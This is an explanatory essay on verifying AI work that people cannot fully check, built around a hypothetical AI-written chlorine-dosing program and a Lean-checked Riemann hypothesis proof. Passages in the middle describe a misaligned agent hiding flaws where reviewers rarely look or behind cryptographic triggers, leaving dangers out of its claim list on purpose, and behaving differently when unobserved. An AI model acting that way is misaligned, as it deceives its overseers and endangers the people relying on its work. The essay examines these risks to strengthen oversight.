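# Relying on AI outputs that people cannot check or understand

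## What it means to check, to understand and to trust an AI output

People increasingly act on work from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they could not have produced themselves and cannot fully check. The work may be a mathematical proof, a computer program, a data analysis or medical advice. It may also be an action already completed by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Here, "output" means any of these, and the "reviewer" is the person who must accept or reject it.

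In a hypothetical case, a water utility asks an AI agent to write new software to control the chemicals at a treatment plant, and the agent delivers 10,000 lines of code. Every minute, the program reads the water's flow, acidity, temperature and chlorine content and sets the pumps that add chlorine and other chemicals. Too little chlorine lets dangerous microbes survive, and too much can make people ill. An engineer who knows water treatment well and programming moderately well must approve the program before the plant uses it. The program passes all the automatic tests. Reading every line would take 50 hours at 200 lines an hour, and the utility wants a decision by Friday.

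### Three grounds for acceptance

The engineer could inspect the output itself by reading the code, running it on last year's sensor records, and comparing its doses with the ones that human operators chose. How much this shows depends on the engineer's time and skill, and also on luck, since last year's records may not include the conditions in which the program would fail.

A certificate is extra material that lets a simple procedure confirm a result without anyone following the reasoning, which means less work for the engineer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. For the dosing program, the agent might supply a formal proof that no combination of sensor readings makes the program order more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A small proof-checking program can check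 the proof line by line, and if it accepts the proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it or why. The engineer still needs to check the specification, the exact statement of what the output should achieve. This one sets a maximum dose but no minimum, so a program that added no chlorine at all would satisfy it.

The remaining ground is trust in the source. The agent may have served other utilities well, for example, or its developer may have published good test results. Philosophers call belief based on such trust epistemic dependence, and patients depend on surgeons in much the same way. Unlike the other grounds, trust is not verification, which means establishing that an output is correct by a check that does not rely on statements from the system that produced it.

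In practice people mix checking, understanding and trust. A sensible engineer might demand a certificate for the dose ceiling, read the few hundred lines that handle sensor failures, and take the display screens on trust. People often rely on trust without noticing. An engineer who relies on passing tests that the agent wrote, for example, is trusting the agent to have covered what matters, even though this looks like inspection.

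Decisions like this, usually with lower stakes, are now ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. By their own accounts, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, which could mean that the outputs were good or that nobody checked them carefully. People also follow some of the work less closely than they did. In its Economic Index report for June, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, compared two ways of getting Claude to write a blog post or article. The median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its tool for longer autonomous work, contained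 a single human prompt.

### Verifying without understanding, and the reverse

Someone understands an output if they can say why it is right, what it depends on and what would change if part of it changed. Suppose the proof of the dose ceiling runs to 40,000 lines and the checker accepts it. The engineer has then verified that the program never orders more than 4 milligrams, but may not know why. The same gap between verifying and understanding can arise on a larger scale in mathematics, where AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

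The opposite case is harder to spot because it feels like success. Suppose the agent attaches a clear two-page summary, which explains that the program raises the chlorine dose as the temperature falls because chlorine kills microbes more slowly in cold water. The engineer knows the chemistry, follows every step and could explain it to a colleague. But when the temperature sensor fails, the program keeps using the last reading. If the sensor fails in August and nobody replaces it, the program will still be dosing for warm water in December. The tests didn't reveal this because they all supplied fresh readings. An error that passes every automatic check and shows no outward sign is a silent defect. The engineer understood the design in the summary, but the program departs from it in one place.

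Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides some evidence on how people divide such work with a coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. A session counted as a verified success if a model that read the transcript judged it successful and there was at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests. This standard is much weaker than verification proper, because the dosing program would meet it despite the sensor defect. Anthropic also did not measure whether users could explain the code they ended up with.

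Knowing the subject made more difference to success than having a programming job. Sessions whose users seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. An engineer who knows more about water than about code may therefore be at less of a disadvantage. But models inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the gap may come from how the models interpreted them.

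Even when a certificate guarantees a result, people still need to understand it, mostly after approval, when something unexpected happens. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to take it. Suppose a plant operator sees the chlorine dose double. This may be a fault or the right response to dirty river water, and a proof of the dose ceiling does not help to decide which. An operator who cannot tell is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control. One employee in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is one person's remark, but it fits the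 pattern, because the employee noticed the missing understanding only when things stopped working.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose testing comprehension by having the people responsible explain the work to an independent auditor without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. Their claim is reasonable for a whole program that must run for years, but it is too strong for a single certified property, because the dose ceiling holds whether or not the engineer can explain it.

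### What alignment adds to the decision

When the engineer can neither inspect the program well enough nor get a certificate for it, they have to decide whether to use it based on how far they trust the agent. The agent may lack the skill to write a safe dosing program, or it may have the skill and deliver an unsafe one anyway. Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves the intentions and interests of the people it works for, and only the second case is misalignment. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives researchers a way to test for this difference. Under its definitions, a system is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little extra training on good examples, would make it perform well. A capable system that still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task is misaligned on that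 task.

Researchers have not fully settled what an aligned system should be aligned with. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) considers instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ. For example, a water plant manager might instruct an agent to cut chemical costs by 10%, intending it to do so without lowering safety. The manager and every customer also have an interest in water that stays safe during a flood, which nobody thought to mention. The agent could follow the instruction exactly without fulfilling the manager's intention or serving that interest.

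Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results. If a supplier delivers mislabelled chlorine and customers fall ill, the agent that wrote the program may still have done exactly what everyone wanted. A program with the sensor defect may run for years without hurting anyone because the sensor happens not to fail. The utility therefore has to specify what it wants before it sees the results.

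Some researchers count checkability as part of alignment. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), a model that gives correct answers but leaves users unable to verify them fails at one kind of alignment, however truthful it is. It is reasonable to want answers that users can verify, but it is clearer to treat checkability and alignment as separate ideas. An agent could serve the utility faithfully and still write a program that no engineer can check, and the engineer may then be unable to tell it from a careless agent.

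Much of the alignment of current systems comes from approval training, which rewards a model for outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, rate as good. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This rewards outputs that look right to the raters, which are usually but not always right.

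### Scalable oversight, from 2016 to now

The worry that people might not be able to judge enough of an AI system's work predates today's chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name scalable oversight, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally the robot would learn from the verdict of a user who had spent a few hours examining the office in detail. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on that check. One remedy the paper proposed was to give the robot the true verdict on a small fraction of its attempts and let it learn which quick checks predict that verdict, and when.

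In that version of the problem, a careful person could always tell a clean office from a dirty one, and the only obstacle was the time and effort of checking. By 2022 the emphasis had moved, and Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The engineer at the water utility faces the 2016 problem if finding the sensor defect would take 50 hours of reading and only a few are available, and the 2022 problem if even a year of reading might not reveal it.

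Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching to study the harder problem before such systems existed. Researchers pick tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. In a simplified trial, the team replaced the experts with questions whose answers it already knew: 100 multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and 100 questions about long stories that participants had five minutes to look through. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

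The result was encouraging for its time, but the groups were tiny. Five people worked on each task, and the team excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. The design also needs someone who knows the right answers. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work passes beyond what experts can understand. If so, the 2016 version of the problem is more urgent.

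### The circle between checking and alignment

An engineer who cannot check the program must rely on the agent's alignment. But the agent's developer trained and tested that alignment largely by having people judge outputs. Their judgments are good evidence about the system where they judge well, but otherwise mostly reflect what persuaded them. The evidence for the agent's alignment is therefore weakest when users cannot check an output and have only its alignment to rely on.

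Methods for scalable oversight have the same problem, because someone has to establish that they work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate performance on the tasks that need such methods. The survey also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained this way appears to be misbehaving. The operator watching the chlorine dose double faces this question. An operator who overrules the system loses the benefit of any superior judgement it has, but one who defers to it serves no function.

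Bowkis (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describes the same circularity in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria of success and that people systematically misjudge. Agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. One reason Bowkis gives is that optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but an example shows why it should worry the engineer too. Suppose that 10 of every 100 programs from an agent contain a dangerous defect, and that review catches 8 of the 10. Two bad programs get through alongside 90 good ones, so an approved program has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the 10 defects are instead of a kind that reviewers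 tend to overlook, and the same review catches only 2, then 8 bad programs get through and the chance rises to about 8%. The engineer does the same work in both cases, so even the value of inspection depends on how the developer trained the agent.

This circularity has exceptions. A proof that the program never exceeds the dose ceiling holds whether or not the agent is aligned, provided that the specification is right. The general results Großmann collects on the difficulty of verifying alignment concern the worst case over an unlimited range of inputs, whereas a dosing program has a handful of sensors with known ranges. People can also check some outputs later, as when the utility samples the water and measures the chlorine. And they can test an agent on problems whose answers they already know and, if it does well, trust it on problems they cannot judge. This assumes that the agent works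 the same way when nobody can check its output as when somebody can.

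## Finding out what can be checked and what it costs

The engineer must take on trust whatever parts of the dosing program they can't check by Friday. Checking work is often far easier than producing it, so people can safely use some work they could never have done themselves. But how much easier depends on which claim about the output is being checked, and for some claims checking is no easier at all.

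### Why checking is often easier than producing

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a person can check a filled grid in a minute or two by confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it can be much wider. In September 2026, Weis published the two factors of a 270-digit number that had been a public challenge to codebreakers, in *RSA-896* (2026). Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software, and the search took ten days and would have taken a single graphics processor about 30 years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. A laptop can multiply the two factors and compare the result with the original number in far less than a second. This was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026),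 in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, and the first was just as easy to check.

Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check within such a limit. "Does this grid have a solution?" is in NP, for grids of any size, because a filled grid is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. In June 2026, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, said that the field did not even have a viable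 approach to the problem.

The gap between the difficulty of finding a solution and that of checking it can also turn out smaller than people thought. In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, against the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the proof does not make P equal to NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. Such a result does not harm reviewers, because a faster way to find solutions does not make them slower to check.

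A reliable check that takes little effort also makes an unreliable producer useful. If an agent solves a problem on one attempt in ten, 30 independent attempts will include a correct answer more than 95% of the time, and the checker will pick it out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula. With a perfect checker, the chance of success after k attempts is about 1 − e^(−pk), where p is the chance of success on each. The checker has to be sound, because every attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get past a weak one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) recommends building on formal proof checkers for this reason, since flattery has no effect on them.

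Other tasks are little or no easier to check than to do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check solutions, found that Sudoku and 3-SAT were easy to verify, while recalling a fact or multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) took about the same knowledge to check as to do. However, the difficulty of checking either of the last two depends on what the checker has available. Someone with a source to consult, for example, doesn't need to know the fact already. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) studied questions that require an AI agent to search the web for an obscure fact. Confirming a proposed answer usually took fewer searches and other tool calls than finding it, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the question.

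In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check matrix multiplication with much less work than redoing it. To test whether A times B equals C, the checker multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same list. Each trial exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, so 20 trials miss it less than once in a million. Other tasks that look as hard to check as to do may also have easier checks that nobody has found yet.

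### Why the advantage disappears

Some claims have no known short certificate. If the dosing program can order an overdose, one set of sensor readings that triggers it is enough to prove that. But no single example can prove that no readings ever trigger an overdose. The engineer could test every case if there were few enough. Suppose each of the four sensors can give 1,000 readings. A computer testing a million combinations a second would get through all trillion in 12 days. But the program also stores earlier readings, which is how the fault with the broken temperature sensor arises. Testing every combination over just two successive minutes would take about 30 billion years.

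A formal proof can sometimes replace that testing, but no method produces one for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. Großmann cites a related result that deciding whether a neural network satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for simple networks and impossible in general for architectures that can carry out any computation. The engineer can still ask for a program simple enough to prove things about. Debate between two AI systems is another proposed way to overcome the limits of short certificates.

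Checking an answer also doesn't help much if the question left out something important. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) retells Herodotus's story of Croesus, the king of Lydia, who tested seven oracles on a question whose answer only he knew. The oracle at Delphi answered correctly. Croesus then asked it whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, which turned out to be his own. The source was reliable and the answer was true, but Croesus had not asked which empire. The utility could make a similar mistake if it specified only how much chlorine the water must contain as it leaves the plant. Chlorine breaks down on its way through the pipes, so a program could meet the specification while the farthest houses received almost none.

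Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, contrast a compiler error, which appears within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose results take years to appear. They also mention thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. If the dosing program keeps the water slightly too acidic, the pipes will corrode slowly, and closer checking this week will not reveal leaks that have not formed yet.

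Parts that work well alone can also fail together. Catalini and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one large sell order and to each other, and buyers withdrew from the US stock market within minutes. At the water plant, the dosing program might wait ten minutes to measure the effect of each dose change, while a separate program changes the flow every five minutes. Each program would pass its own tests, yet the dose could swing up and down all day. A program with 20 modules has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that might interact.

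An output can be too long for one person to review even when every line is simple. The utility could divide the 50 hours of reading among five engineers, but then none of them would see how the parts fit together. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an account of the work by Catalini and colleagues, that people still try to review AI-written code line by line, but the code often ships anyway when there is too much to review.

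All these difficulties arise even when an agent does its honest best. An agent trying to hide a flaw could put it where reviewers rarely look, or make it appear only after one exact sequence of readings that no test would produce by chance. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a flaw hidden with cryptographic methods can take more computation to find than any checker could manage. Whether the engineer needs to worry about deliberately hidden flaws depends on the agent's alignment, so this cause is the hardest to assess from the code.

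### Sorting an output into claims

These causes affect different parts of an output, so the engineer can get a more precise answer by splitting the program into separate claims than by asking whether the whole program can be checked. The engineer can then mark each claim as checkable by machine, by a person, by waiting, or not at all.

| Claim about the dosing program | How to check it | Time needed |
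|---|---|---|
| It never orders more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre | Machine: a proof checker | Minutes, if the agent supplies a proof |
| It raises an alarm when the temperature sensor stops updating | Machine: a test that freezes the reading | An hour to write the test |
| The dose limits in the specification suit this plant | Person: someone who knows the local water | Half a day |
| Water at the farthest taps still contains enough chlorine | Waiting: samples from those taps | Weeks, and again each season |
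| The treated water does not corrode the pipes | Waiting: inspections | Years |
| No unforeseen combination of faults leads to a dangerous dose | Not at all | – |

Narrow claims are easier to check than whole outputs. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating AI agents, describes giving each checking agent one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim must meet. A checker that solved the whole problem again could add its own errors to the original ones. People also find it easier to check whether an alarm sounds when a sensor freezes than to judge whether 10,000 lines of code are good.

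Checks labelled "machine" vary widely in strength. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) separates formal checks, which are decisive within a precisely defined system, from empirical ones, such as test suites, which give probable conclusions from observation. A proof of the dose ceiling covers all readings, whereas the frozen-sensor test covers only the readings that somebody thought to freeze. The paper adds another kind of check, which institutions have to carry out, for decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities, such as hiring.

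Someone must also check that the list is complete, because a program can satisfy every claim on it and still cause harm that nobody listed. The agent can draft the list in seconds, but an agent that overlooked a danger when writing the program will probably overlook it again, and a misaligned one could leave it out on purpose. The engineer should therefore list the ways the plant could hurt people before reading the agent's version.

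Redesigning the system can move a claim out of the last row. The engineer might never establish that the program's 10,000 lines handle every fault safely, but they could add a separate device that measures the chlorine in the treated water and switches control to an operator when the level leaves the safe range. The important claim is then that this device works, and the device may need only 100 lines of code and its own sensor. If nobody can check a claim even after a redesign, the utility has to rely on trust or limit the possible damage, for example by letting the program only recommend doses for the first month.

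### What a spot check can find

When there are too many items to check, reviewers take a sample. Suppose the agent has also copied 5,000 handwritten maintenance records into a database, and 5% of the entries are wrong. The probability that 60 random entries are all correct is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so a check of 60 entries finds at least one error about 95% of the time. The size of the database hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

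For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the engineer needs a sample of about 3 divided by the error rate. That is 60 entries if 5% are wrong, 300 if 1% are, and 3,000 if 0.1% are. This assumes they recognise every error they see. If they notice only 60% of errors, the chance of catching at least one in the 60-entry sample falls to about 84%, when 5% of entries are wrong.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious flaws. If one of 10,000 lines of code contains a fatal flaw, reading 500 random lines finds it 5% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require reading 9,500. The sensor defect is even harder to find this way because it is an omission. Every line may do what it appears to do, but none checks whether the temperature reading is fresh, so a reviewer who looks at scattered lines could read all of them without noticing the problem.

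The engineer can do better by choosing where to read. If there is a 60% chance that a dangerous flaw involves the 500 lines that handle sensors and pumps, reading those lines gives a 60% chance of coming across it, compared with 5% for a random sample of the same size. However, an agent that wanted to hide something could predict which lines the engineer would choose, but not which lines a random sample would include. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the time on the risky parts and the rest on random lines, reading more random lines the less the agent is trusted. Even random reading will not help much if the flaw is small and looks harmless.

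### When review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the chance of an error, times the chance that the review catches it, times the loss the error would cause.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dosing program contains a dangerous defect, that the defect would eventually cost $5 million in illness, repairs and compensation, and that an hour of the engineer's time costs $100. Suppose also that the engineer recognises the defect 80% of the time when they read the relevant code as a whole. Real catch rates vary, and 80% may be too high. This example assumes the same rate for random reading, although random reading would do worse on a defect like the missing sensor check.

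| Review | Chance of finding the defect, if there is one | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 lines | 80% | $400,000 | $5,000 |
| 500 random lines | 4% | $20,000 | $250 |
| The 500 lines for sensors and pumps | 48% | $240,000 | $250 |

All three reviews save more than they cost, and reading the riskiest lines first gives more than half of the benefit for a twentieth of the cost. The remaining 9,500 lines are still worth reading, since they add $160,000 of expected savings for $4,750. Even if running the old system for another week costs $10,000, the utility should postpone the decision. If a fault in the display screens is only cosmetic, with a loss of $2,000 and the same probabilities of 10% and 80%, checking them saves $160 on average, which would not cover two hours of work.

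With the same catch rate and loss, the full review would pay for itself even if only one program in 800 had a dangerous defect, so the engineer doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 5% or 20%. The rule is less helpful when the loss is hard to express in money, as it is for deaths.

The rule also does not settle whether to approve the program, because a program can still be too dangerous to use after a review that was well worth its price. As in the earlier example of 100 programs, a full review that finds nothing leaves about a 2% chance of a dangerous defect, or about 8% if the agent's training has favoured defects that reviewers overlook. The expected loss is still roughly $110,000 at 2% and about $410,000 at 8%.

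### Is verification becoming the scarce resource?

Catalini and colleagues base a theory of the whole economy on a similar comparison. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can afford to verify. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is w × t ÷ S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until people learn whether the result is right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A longer delay raises the cost because the expert remains responsible for the result until then. Each task also has a verification budget, which is the most that anyone will pay to have it checked.

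Firms give a task to agents when that costs less than human labour. If people can also afford to verify the result, the task falls in the paper's "safe industrial zone". If they can't, it falls in the "runaway risk zone", where firms still have a reason to use agents. Tasks that are expensive to automate stay with people, whether or not anyone can verify the results. More computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while people take years to build experience. Hiring better experts may not help, because verification becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their experience.

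In the model, harm comes from work that is both unverified and misaligned. The amount of harm is (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × the total work that agents do, where alignment ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose agents complete 1,000 jobs a week, people can verify 700 of them, and alignment is 0.9. The harmful amount is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 30 jobs. If the agents' output doubles while alignment and the number of verified jobs stay the same, the harmful amount more than quadruples, to 130 jobs.

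This is a persuasive account of why a fixed number of reviewers becomes a problem, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. The model ties verification to human time, yet some checks need almost none. Pesce points out that a proof checker does the same work no matter how capable the system that wrote the proof is. Catalini and colleagues would answer that once a check becomes measurable, as a software test is, it counts as production rather than verification. That answer weakens their claim, because verification then means whatever machines cannot yet do, which makes it scarce partly by definition. The argument still holds for some of the work at the water plant, where people would have to decide what the program should achieve and judge the cases that no test covers.

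The cost formula also captures delay well but leaves out most of the reasons why checking is hard. A program of 10,000 lines takes 50 hours to read even if the engineer can run it immediately, yet the formula includes neither the program's length nor the interactions between its parts. The model also treats each task as either affordable to verify or not, although the engineer can get nearly half the protection they want for $250.

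In the model, unverified work adds nothing to useful output, even when alignment is perfect and the work does no harm. This is too pessimistic. Nine out of ten unchecked dosing programs in the example above would be free of dangerous defects, and an unchecked meeting summary is usually worth having. Konrad and colleagues note that societies have long relied on experts whose reasoning they cannot inspect, using exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The model is also too optimistic about harm, which it treats as zero under perfect alignment, because an agent that wants exactly what the utility wants can still make mistakes.

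AI checkers could relieve the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues assume that they mostly create false confidence because they share the blind spots of the systems they check. How true this is depends on which model checks which. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the benefit of checking varied with the solver's accuracy when a different model did the checking, but not when a model checked its own work. The study does not measure shared blind spots directly, but it is a reason not to assume that they reduce the value of every AI checker by the same large amount.

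Catalini and colleagues expect firms to cut their verification budgets when they bear little of the damage from their agents' mistakes. Suppose the utility would have to pay only $50,000 of the $5 million, and its customers would bear the rest. A full review would then cost the utility $5,000 and save it only $4,000 on average. A manager who looks only at the utility's accounts would cancel the review, although it would save the town as a whole $400,000 on average.

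## Accepting a machine-checked result that nobody understands

A formal proof of the dose ceiling would spare the engineer from reading the code behind that one claim, provided that the proof checker is sound and the specification is right. Mathematicians recently had to establish both conditions on a much larger scale. In November 2026 they accepted a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their field's most famous open problem, within a day of its release, although nobody could have read it that quickly.

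### How a proof assistant works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people leave it to programs called proof assistants. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

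A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, a post on the blog overreacted, starts with a theorem whose statement is "2 = 2". In place of a proof, it first has "sorry", a placeholder that lets people work on the rest of a file before finishing the proof.

Lean treats each statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" is a function that takes a proof that some number is divisible by 4 and returns a proof that the number is even. To check a step that applies this function to 12, a program only has to confirm that the input is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. If someone supplied a proof that 12 is divisible by 3, the types would not match and the program would reject the step. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, but checking them requires no insight.

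Lean's kernel does this checking. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as a small trusted component that every proof has to pass. People can tolerate mistakes in the software that helps them write proofs, or in an AI system that searches for proofs, because the kernel checks whatever these tools produce.

Proofs can also build on earlier ones. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

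### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis says that all the other zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if true, the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

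On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the note. Alpöge says that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right way to carry them over to the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November.

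The note came with no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. At the engineer's rate of 200 lines an hour, reading the Lean code would take 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years.

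Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained what to do with such a proof. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his blog post, poses four questions about any collection of Lean code, especially one that an AI wrote. They amount to a procedure:

| Question | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Reads the statement, and every definition behind it that experts have not already vetted |
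| 2. Does the code compile? | Builds everything from the source code, on an isolated machine |
| 3. Does the code prove that statement? | Writes the statement in a separate file, uses a tool to match it to the theorem proved, and lists the axioms used |
| 4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel? | Exports the proof and runs it through other, up-to-date checkers |

Machines can do nearly all the work of the last three steps. The first needs someone who knows the subject.

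### Does the statement say what people mean?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a plausible attempt to state it in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because the statement is well formed. The statement should have required a, b and c to be greater than 0.

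People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Stating something true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembered to exclude 0 but wrote "n = 4" instead of "n ≥ 3". Fermat proved that case in the 17th century, so the kernel would rightly accept a proof, and the file might still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem". The dosing specification with a maximum dose but no minimum has the same weakness.

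For the Riemann hypothesis, this step was easy. Mathlib already had a one-line statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is a trivial zero or s = 1. The trivial zeros are written as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, with the "+ 1" making the list start at −2, since n can be 0. At s = 1, the zeta function has no finite value, but Lean still assigns it one.

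The release also proved a generalisation to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, with statements of its own. *The Twenty Lines*, on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, shows that changing one symbol would make two of these statements false. They cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Changing this to "at least 0" would be wrong because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

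OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows what can go wrong at this step when there are too many results to read carefully. The release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that many of the proofs came with Lean versions. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

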